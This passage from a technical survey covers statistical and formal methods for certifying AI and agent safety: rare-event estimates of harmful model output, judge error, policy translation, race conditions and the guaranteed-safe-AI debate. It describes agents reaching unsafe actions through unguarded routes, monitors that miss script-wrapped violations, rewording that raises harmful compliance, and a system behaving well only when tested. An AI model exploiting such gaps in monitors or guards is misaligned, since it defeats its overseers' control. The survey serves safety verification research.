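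For a language model, the biased version can be the same model with its internal values shifted towards harmful answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applies this to 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer, it complied with 1.6 percent of the requests. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it complied at least once with 74 percent of them. Estimates from the biased models generally matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

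The comparison left out requests with no harmful answer among 10,000 ordinary ones, so it doesn't show how accurate the method is for the rarest failures. If the biased model seldom produces one kind of failure, the estimate can be far too low without any sign of a problem. The method also needs access to the model's weights.

*Splitting* divides a rare event into stages that are each fairly common. If a violation requires passing six levels of danger, and one in ten of the runs that reach a level pass it, the probability p of a violation is one in a million. An engineer can estimate each factor of 1/10 from about a thousand runs by copying the runs that pass a level and continuing the copies.

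Liu and colleagues apply this idea while a language model writes. Suppose there are 100 unfinished answers, each with a weight of 0.01, and 5 of them look likely to turn harmful. The algorithm can replace all 100 with 50 copies drawn from the suspicious group and 50 from the rest. The suspicious copies have a weight of 0.001 each and the others 0.019, so each group keeps its total weight. Once the answers are finished, the estimate is the total weight of the harmful ones. A poor choice of groups makes the estimate noisier, but its average over many repetitions is still correct.

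On one prompt for a small story-writing model, three versions of Liu and colleagues' method estimated the chance of a toxic story at 1.19 to 1.29 in 100,000. Angell and colleagues' method gave 1.67, and the reference value, from ordinary sampling of about a million stories, was 1.24. Liu and colleagues conclude that their method is more accurate, but the reference value is based on only 13 toxic stories, and its 95 percent interval of about 0.7 to 2.1 in 100,000 includes all of these estimates. Each repetition used 14,336 stories, and results varied between repetitions by more than the estimate itself.

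Importance sampling and splitting both need to reach at least one violation. Wu and Hilton point out that this can be impossible, for example when a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can find an input that gives a particular hash, yet the probability of that hash is easy to calculate by treating the output as random. They therefore also tried to extrapolate from a model's internal values. They tested small transformers on events with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, using over 4 billion samples to find the true probabilities. With a budget of 65,536 samples, extrapolation did better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling.

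In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) apply splitting to those internal values. Their method was less biased than Wu and Hilton's extrapolation, which tends to overestimate, though they note that overestimates may be preferable for a safety audit. Neither method gives a certified upper bound, since both rely on a simplified description of the model's internal values.

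### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* turns past errors into a safety margin for the next prediction. Suppose a delivery robot predicts where a pedestrian will be in two seconds. Engineers record its error in 99 encounters and sort the errors by size. If the 95th smallest is 0.8 metres, the next error will be at most 0.8 metres with at least 95 percent probability, so the robot can keep that much extra distance.

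The argument depends on *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the encounters is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted list, and in 95 of them it is no larger than the 95th smallest of the old errors. For n past errors and a tolerated failure rate α, the margin is the kth smallest past error, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable, but successive moments of one encounter usually aren't, so engineers have to count whole encounters.

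The 95 percent is an average over possible sets of recorded encounters as well as over new encounters. With 99 recorded encounters, a particular margin will usually hold between 91 and 98 percent of the time. The 95 percent is also an average over situations, so the margin could hold 99 percent of the time by day and 80 percent at night.

### When the assumptions fail

#### The rule says "always"

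Each sampled run is finite, and as with bounded model checking, the result doesn't cover longer runs, so short runs would miss the payment agent's memory fault. If every step carries the same independent risk of breaking the rule, however small, an endless run will almost certainly break it.

One reply is to divide the work into finite tasks and reset the system after each. The rule then has to hold only within a task, but the agent loses its memory at each reset.

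Another approach is to assume that the system has finitely many states and that every possible step has a known minimum probability, such as 1 percent. If a run visits a state 500 times and never takes a particular step, that step is probably impossible, because otherwise the chance of missing it would be at most 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 percent. An engineer can use this to infer that a run has entered a group of states it will never leave. But someone has to justify the 1 percent, and the argument fails for an agent whose message counter keeps growing, because the agent never returns to the same state.

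A supermartingale proof needs neither assumption, but it requires a model of the system.

#### The deployment distribution shifts

*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) studies models that answer a question only if their stated confidence is above a threshold. The thresholds were chosen on science exam questions to keep the error rate at 20 percent or less. On questions about common misconceptions, all five models exceeded that rate, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points.

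Engineers can allow for a limited shift between testing and deployment by certifying a stricter bound. If no run becomes more than ten times as likely in deployment, the violation probability grows at most tenfold. To guarantee a violation probability of at most 0.1 percent in use, they must then certify 0.01 percent in testing, which takes 30,000 clean runs instead of 3,000. The factor of ten is an assumption about deployment, and no factor is large enough to cover a kind of input that never occurred in testing.

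#### An adversary picks the inputs

An attacker can deliberately submit an input that would otherwise occur once in a billion times. Even harmless changes in wording can have large effects. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request 25 times. In one case, rewording raised the chance that Qwen2.5-7B would comply from 0.02 to 45 percent.

Wu and Hilton suggest testing on a distribution broad enough to give every possible input some probability, then showing that failures are extremely rare. If the attacker's input has a probability of one in a billion under that distribution, ordinary sampling would need about 3 billion runs without a failure to rule it out.

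Engineers can also sample from a distribution of attacks, but the bound then covers only attackers who behave like the sample. *SCARCE* (2026) points out that searching for the strongest attack can show that a model is breakable but not how likely it is to fail in normal use. To protect against every input, engineers need a proof or a monitor that blocks the forbidden action.

#### The model is updated

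A certificate applies to one version of a model, with particular instructions, tools and settings. If any of these changes, the old runs come from the wrong distribution, so the engineer has to draw new ones.

*AgentAssay* (2026) adapts software regression tests to this problem. An agent passes only if the lower confidence limit on its success rate is above a threshold, so an agent below the threshold passes at most 5 percent of the time. With the two-sided interval it uses, a threshold of 95 percent requires 72 successes in a row, and a threshold of 99.9 percent requires about 3,700. Each update requires a new set of runs and carries the same 5 percent risk. If a company tests 20 updates that are all just below the threshold, one of them may well pass.

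#### The judge makes mistakes

People can't read millions of answers, so another language model usually checks which ones break the rule. If it misses half the violations, the true probability of a violation is twice the measured one.

*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) uses the Clopper-Pearson formula to put an upper bound on a judge's miss rate from labelled attacks. For example, if a judge catches all 59 violations in a labelled sample, it misses at most 5 percent of violations, with 95 percent confidence. If the judge's verdicts on sampled runs give a bound of 0.1 percent on the violation rate, correcting for missed violations raises it to 0.1/0.95, or about 0.105 percent. Each of the two bounds can fail 5 percent of the time, so the combined confidence drops to 90 percent.

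The labelled violations have to resemble the ones the system produces, and rare ones are hard to collect. Angell and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could cause harm in ways that no judge detects. False alarms are also a problem. If real violations occur once in a million runs and the judge wrongly flags one clean run in a thousand, people will have to review about 1,000 false alarms for each real violation.

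The definition of a violation may also change after the test. In one of Liu and colleagues' experiments, a broader definition of toxicity raised the true rate from 4 to 29 in 100,000. Their old samples still gave estimates between 28 and 33 in 100,000, because they came from the unmodified model. Samples from Angell and colleagues' method, which targeted the original definition, gave an estimate of 12 in 100,000.

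### Reusing short simulations for long drives

Testing a self-driving car on every combination of roads requires many long simulations. *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications* (Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues, 2026) simulates four short road segments separately: a straight road, a curve, an intersection and a roundabout. It then uses an extension of the testing toolkit VerifAI to combine the results and estimate what would happen on longer routes.

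One rule forbids more than one near-stop per drive, so the method has to record how many near-stops have already happened. Suppose 80 percent of drives leave the straight road with no near-stops and 20 percent leave with one. At the intersection, 95 percent of the drives with none and 70 percent of the drives with one stay within the limit. The estimated share of drives that obey the rule over the whole route is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.7, or 90 percent.

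Cars also enter the intersection at different speeds and angles depending on what came before. The method corrects for this with importance sampling, giving more weight to intersection runs whose starting states are common at the end of the straight road. This assumes that the controller's decisions depend only on the current state and that the simulated starting states overlap with those on the longer route.

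Pomalapally and colleagues tested a neural network controller on seven routes and four rules, which makes 28 combinations. They compared 1,000 runs of each whole route with 1,000 runs of each piece. For most combinations, the two estimates were within about 5 percentage points of each other, and the largest difference was 11.6. By Hoeffding's inequality, an estimate from 1,000 runs can be off by 4.3 points.

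However, the method tends to overestimate compliance, which is the unsafe direction for an error. For the two safety rules on the five routes with a fixed order, the combined estimate of compliance was higher than the direct one in nine of ten cases. For near-stops on one route, the combined estimate was 61.6 percent and the direct one was 53.8 percent. The method's corrections also rely on estimated densities that are exact only in the limit of infinite data, so the result has no confidence bound like the ones above.

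With 15 minutes of simulation, the new method generated 14.6 times as many runs on average, and its estimates were off by 2.9 points, compared with 3.9 for direct sampling. But Pomalapally and colleagues measured each method against its own results from the earlier experiment, so these figures don't include bias. When both methods had the same total computing time for a single route, they were about equally accurate. The new method saves computing time by using the same short runs for many routes.

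*ScenicProver* (2025) splits the system into components instead of splitting the route. It combines proofs about some components with tests of others. On two examples, this produced a stronger result than testing alone with the same number of tests.

### Certificates for language models and agents

Several recent certificates for language models show that a model is unsafe. *BEAVER* (2025) calculates limits on a model's behaviour for one prompt at a time, then applies the Clopper-Pearson formula to a random sample of prompts. With 95 percent confidence, at least 42 percent of the adversarial prompts in its privacy test are risky for each of five models. In its toxicity test, this lower bound is 83 percent or more for three of the models, but only 14 and 26 percent for the other two.

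Nazeri and colleagues prove lower bounds on the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to a single prompt. They explore the possible answers word by word and add up the probabilities of the harmful ones they find. The true probability can't be lower than this sum. In one test, they asked a small Llama model for bomb ingredients. Ordinary sampling produced no harmful answer and gave an interval from 0 to 5.2 percent. With the same number of generated tokens, the search gave a lower bound of 4 in 10 million. But this result depends on a crude rule that counts any answer mentioning one of three chemicals as harmful.

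Upper bounds are harder to get. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* could certify an error rate of at most 20 percent for only three combinations of model and question set, and a rate of at most 10 percent for none.

For agents, *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) counts whole missions as successes or failures. If an agent takes ten steps and each succeeds 99 percent of the time, the mission succeeds between 90 and 99 percent of the time, depending on whether the failures tend to occur together. Counting missions removes the need to know how step failures are related, but the missions must still be independent and come from one distribution.

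The main obstacle for agents is the cost of each run. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) applies statistical model checking to a simulation in which a language model controls one participant. Twenty runs were enough to estimate an average to within a narrow interval, but they took 8,917 seconds, compared with about 2 seconds without the language model. At that speed, the zero-violation formula would require the following:

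| 95% upper bound | Clean runs | Time on one machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 1.5 days |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 15 days |
| One in a million | about 3 million | 42 years |

More machines would shorten the time but not reduce the total computation.

*ProbGuard* (2025) uses sampled runs to build a monitor rather than a certificate. It groups an agent's states into a few categories and estimates from past traces how often the agent moves from one to another. While the agent runs, the monitor calculates the probability that it will stay safe and intervenes if that probability falls below a threshold. The accuracy of the prediction depends on the quality of the categories and traces. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of specification and verification methods, lists ProbGuard as the only study in its collection that treats the safety of LLM agents probabilistically.

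## How a proved rule can still fail in use

A proof shows that a formula is true of a model. The formula may not express the rule that people intended, the model may not match the program that runs, and events outside the model may change what the program's actions do. A solver can't detect any of these problems by itself, because it only checks the formula against the model.

### A rule whose condition never arises

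Suppose the payment agent needs a manager's approval for any payment above 50. The formal rule is "whenever the agent commits with p > 50, a manager has approved the payment earlier". The developers forgot to add a guard that enforces this rule. A verifier should reject the agent, because it can reserve 60 and commit without approval.

Now suppose an engineer types 500 instead of 50 in the rule's condition. The existing guard never lets p exceed 100, so the condition is never true. An agent breaks a conditional rule only if the condition is true and the requirement is false, so the verifier reports that the rule holds in every run. Logicians say that such a rule holds *vacuously*. The proof is correct, but the agent can still spend 60 without approval.

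*Vacuity checking* catches this mistake. The verifier tries to prove that the rule's condition never arises, which here means that the agent never commits with p > 500. If the proof succeeds, the tool warns the engineer. With the correct number, the proof fails and the tool returns a run that reserves 60 and commits. The earlier test for empty proofs, which removes the negated rule and checks that the rest is satisfiable, misses the mistake because the agent has many possible runs and the error is in the rule.

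The check must consider only reachable states. If a solver searches for any state with p > 500, it returns one with p = 600, and the condition seems possible. Adding the invariant "s ≥ 0, p ≥ 0 and s + p ≤ 100" excludes that state.

Amazon looks for the same kind of mistake when it checks for agent policies that have no effect. The problems Buliani and colleagues list include a forbid rule that forbids nothing.

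Vacuity checking doesn't catch every wrong number. Suppose payments above 50 need approval, but the engineer types 90 instead of 50. A payment of 95 still meets the condition, so the rule isn't vacuous. The verifier finds an unapproved payment of 95, and the developers add a guard that still lets payments from 51 to 90 through without approval. To catch the error, someone has to test the formula on cases with known answers, such as an unapproved payment of 60, which it should reject.

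### Errors in translating policies into logic

Companies write their policies in ordinary language and increasingly use language models to turn them into formulas. Amazon's automated reasoning service extracts variables and rules from a policy document, which people can review. When a chatbot answers a customer, several language models independently translate the answer into the same variables. If the translations are logically equivalent, an SMT solver checks them against the rules. Otherwise, the service reports that the answer is ambiguous and returns two possible interpretations.

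Buliani and colleagues claim "up to 99 percent verification accuracy" for this service. The figure comes from a test on a public set of questions, in which more than 99 percent of the answers the service marked as valid were valid. The figure doesn't measure how many valid answers the service failed to confirm. Suppose 600 of 1,000 answers are valid, and the service marks 300 as valid, 3 of them wrongly. It reaches 99 percent but leaves more than half of the valid answers unconfirmed. Agreement between translations is also weaker evidence than it seems, because several models can misread a phrase in the same way.

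Independent results are much worse. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports a benchmark in which language models translated task descriptions into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. Only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of the translations kept the original meaning. Most were well-formed, so a syntax checker would have accepted them.

The two results aren't directly comparable. Amazon's service can return no verdict, and its figure covers only the answers it marked as valid, while the PDDL figure covers all translations. The survey also gives seven of its nine main findings the lowest rating for certainty, so rates for safety rules could be quite different. Even a low error rate adds up over many rules. If a policy has 50 rules and each translation independently has a 99 percent chance of being right, the chance that all 50 are right is only about 60 percent.

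A solver can help people find these errors by searching for a case on which two translations disagree. If one model translates "large payments need approval" as p > 50 and another as p ≥ 50, the solver returns p = 50. A manager who can't read formulas can still say whether a payment of exactly 50 needs approval.

#### Why "harm" is harder to translate than "above 100"

A program can check whether an "amount above 100" occurs in any state because the system stores the amount, but no variable records harm. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) points out that a formal rule against harming people needs definitions of both harm and causation, neither of which is easy to formalise.

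Suppose the payment agent has 100 to spend and two bills, 80 for electricity and 60 for medicine. It pays for the electricity, and the customer goes without the medicine. Whether the agent caused harm depends on what we compare its action with. If it had done nothing, both bills would still be unpaid, so the payment left nobody worse off. If it had paid for the medicine instead, the customer would have had it, so by that comparison the agent caused harm.

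*Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), the plan for a British research programme, describes rules that limit the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. These rules set the baseline, but someone still has to decide which outcomes are harmful, and the model has to include the customer's health as well as the account.

Engineers can replace "harm" with a condition the system can check, such as "pay for medicine first". The proof then covers only that condition, and people have to judge how well it prevents harm. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using several specifications at once, since any one may be inadequate.

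### Bugs around verified code

Even with the right formula, a proof about a program relies on assumptions about the network, the operating system and the verification tools. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs found by testing such assumptions in three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each system keeps copies of data on several servers and has a computer-checked proof that the copies stay consistent in a specified way.

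| Where the bug was | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require each request to take effect exactly once |
| Verification tools | 3 | Incompatible libraries could make the verifier accept incorrect programs |
| Unverified code that connects the verified program to the network and disks | 11 | Verdi's server assumed that each request arrives in one piece |

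Verdi's server received requests over TCP, a protocol that can deliver a message in several parts. When only part of a request had arrived, the server tried to interpret it and crashed.

Chapar's bugs were less visible. Its proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, a protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. If an old update arrived a second time, the server applied it again and could overwrite newer data. In a shared budget with this fault, a repeated old message could reset s to 0 after the agent had spent 60, and the guard would then let the agent spend another 100.

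Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in verified systems and found 16. Most were where verified code meets other code, in components of only a few hundred lines. None were in the protocols, which the proofs covered. Mature systems without proofs have many protocol bugs, so verification probably prevented errors.

Because these components are small, engineers can test them intensively. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that tests them by, for example, dropping and duplicating messages. It detects 13 of the 16 bugs. They designed it after finding those bugs, so it might detect a smaller share in other systems.

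Later work doesn't provide a comparable count. Huang, Ebersold and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems*, review verified software in use and report considerable disagreement about how practical it is to build. Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* describes bugs in programs based on Raft, the protocol that Verdi implements. Raft has a formal specification, but these programs haven't been proved to follow it. Antithesis sells testing tools, so it has an interest in the conclusion that specifications aren't enough.

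Models can also differ from reality in ways described earlier, such as floating-point rounding in neural networks and inputs that change after sampling.

### Actions that bypass the guard

The payment agent's guard checks only calls to reserve. Suppose the developers also give the agent a web browser, and the agent finds the company's card number in an email. It can now buy something for 500 on a website. The variable s doesn't change, so the invariant s ≤ 100 is still true, but it no longer describes what the company has spent.

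Agent monitors have the same weakness. VIGIL missed violations inside scripts because it recorded each script as a single call. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* also cites a study in which a monitor blocked 94 percent of unsafe actions by agents carrying out transactions. The agents found other unsafe routes, so in most settings they still completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly. This is one study, and Kamath and colleagues found much higher success rates with Agent-C on a benchmark from the same family.

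The remedy is to leave only one route to the action. If a payment service outside the agent holds the only card details and checks every request, the agent can't pay any other way. Amazon's gateway for agents follows this design and blocks any tool call that no policy permits. Developers still have to route every tool through the gateway.

Suppose a company wants to limit its total spending to 100 and runs two payment agents, each with its own s and p and a proof that s ≤ 100. Both proofs are correct, but together the agents can spend 200. The company can instead give each agent a limit of 50. The total limit then follows from the two proofs, but neither agent can make a payment of 60, even if the other has spent nothing. A shared record of s and p avoids this restriction, but it lets both agents change the same numbers.

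### When the state changes between the check and the action

In the model, reserve(a) is a single step, so nothing can happen between checking the guard and increasing p. A real program may read s and p, compare the total with 100 and only then write the new value of p. Suppose agents A and B share one record, without the lock from the earlier example, and each wants to pay 60:

| Order | Event | s afterwards | p afterwards |
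|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A checks that 0 + 0 + 60 ≤ 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | B checks that 0 + 0 + 60 ≤ 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | A adds 60 to p | 0 | 60 |
| 4 | B adds 60 to p | 0 | 120 |
| 5 | A commits | 120 | 0 |

Both checks were correct when the agents made them, but B's result was out of date by the time B acted on it. This is called a *check-then-act race*. The original model has no run like this, so even an unlimited search would not find it. If an engineer splits reserve into one step that checks and another that adds, bounded model checking finds the violation at k = 5.

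The record can also hide the violation from a monitor that relies on it. If B writes p = 60 based on its old reading of 0, the record shows one reservation while two payments of 60 are on the way.

Tests can easily miss a race in ordinary code because the gap between the check and the action may last less than a millisecond. A language model that checks a budget, then takes 30 seconds to compose its request, leaves a much longer gap.

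To remove the race, the program has to make the check and the update *atomic*, meaning that no other step can come between them. A lock or a conditional write does this. With a conditional write, B's request becomes "set p to 60 only if s and p are both still 0". It fails because A has already changed p. B then reads the new values, and the guard blocks the request because 0 + 60 + 60 is more than 100.

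An agent can't lock information that outsiders control. For example, a seller may raise a price after the agent has checked it. To guard against this, the agent can include a maximum price in its order, so that the seller's system rejects the order if the price is higher.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

These remedies protect a payment system, but they don't show how an AI system's actions will affect people or machines. Dalrymple and colleagues propose to include those effects in the proof. Their approach, *guaranteed safe AI*, has three components:

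- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or proves a limit on the probability that it won't.

The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification, over-approximating where feasible. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone can't provide this level of assurance. They point out that OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A system might also recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then.

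#### Can anyone model the physical world well enough?

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that formal safety proofs won't protect against the most serious threats in the near future. One proposed application is a machine that makes DNA and comes with a proof that its products are safe. Dickson argues that researchers would have to simulate a human body for years to predict precisely how a new virus affects people. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes, while a body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require detailed data about its initial state.

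Dickson compares this with the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers verified that the software was free of certain internal faults, but they didn't prove that the landing would succeed or that the computer's hardware would work.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a world model can be sound without being exact. A model that shows only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is enough to prove that it will stay below 60. Such a model doesn't need complete data about the starting conditions. The essay also recommends a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what actually happens and switches to a simpler, safer controller if the two differ.

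In a separate reply, Martinez Suñe rejects Dickson's claim that supporters expect to prove failure rates of zero. The proposal's definition supports him because it allows limits on the probability of failure. But a proof that this probability is at most 1 percent still depends on the world model.

A commenter on Dickson's essay objects that the proposals involve narrower questions than whether any DNA sequence could ever cause harm. For example, a machine could come with a proof that it can't make certain known pathogens. A program can check a sequence against a list of forbidden ones, just as it can check "amount above 100". But the proof wouldn't cover a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list.

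Over-approximation works only if the simplified model still excludes enough possibilities. A model in which anything can happen is sound, but it can't prove any system safe. One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls it "risible" to claim that useful sound models are feasible, and another asks what such a model of human psychology would look like. This objection is strong for a chatbot, because we can't rule out many reactions to a persuasive message. A sound model would have to allow almost any reaction, so the verifier would reject almost every message. For a temperature or the distance between two cars, known physical limits can exclude most possibilities.

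The first commenter also argues that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless. This objection is weaker, because the guarantee holds only if the world model is right, and the monitor checks for signs that the model is wrong.

Dickson also points out that someone who receives a proof about a machine still has to know that the proof describes the machine in front of them. Supporters accept that this is a problem, and Ammann lists it among the open research questions.

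Some critics support a narrower use of the same methods. Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, broadly favours using AI to write verified software, but says this can't replace other work on AI safety.

#### What ARIA's programme has delivered

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed this approach with £59 million. Its Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024, with Dalrymple as its first director, and ends in late 2027. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical settings if a system called a *gatekeeper* checked its outputs against mathematical safety guarantees.

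In 2025, ARIA cancelled an £18 million plan to develop specialised AI for this purpose. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models were improving faster than he had expected and would soon have many of the necessary abilities. ARIA moved the money to tools for writing and checking proofs. Ammann, who later succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

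ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives another reason for the change. The programme had assumed that high-risk AI might not become openly available, which ARIA now considers false. A gatekeeper can't control a model that people can use without going through it, just as the payment guard can't control purchases made in a browser.

Most of the results so far are preparatory. More than 20 theory projects are developing languages for world models, specifications and proofs. A team working on medicine supply chains has interviewed over 80 professionals, built mathematical models and started developing applications with companies. ARIA does not report a deployed AI system with a proved limit on physical harm. It cancelled the planned second round of projects on physical systems and is instead spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects. These will test whether AI can help prove properties of production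 software and hardware.

This shift towards software fits Dickson's view of where formal verification works best. But ARIA cancelled the second round before anyone could try physical modelling at that scale, so the shift doesn't show that physical modelling failed.

The cybersecurity work directly tests the assumptions behind each proof. In its current call for proposals, ARIA requires teams to state them, and a separate team then attacks each verified system. The attackers can look for unprotected routes and faulty connecting code that the proof doesn't cover. Ammann cites an earlier American military programme, HACMS, in which verified components withstood sustained attacks of this kind, including on a helicopter with people on board.
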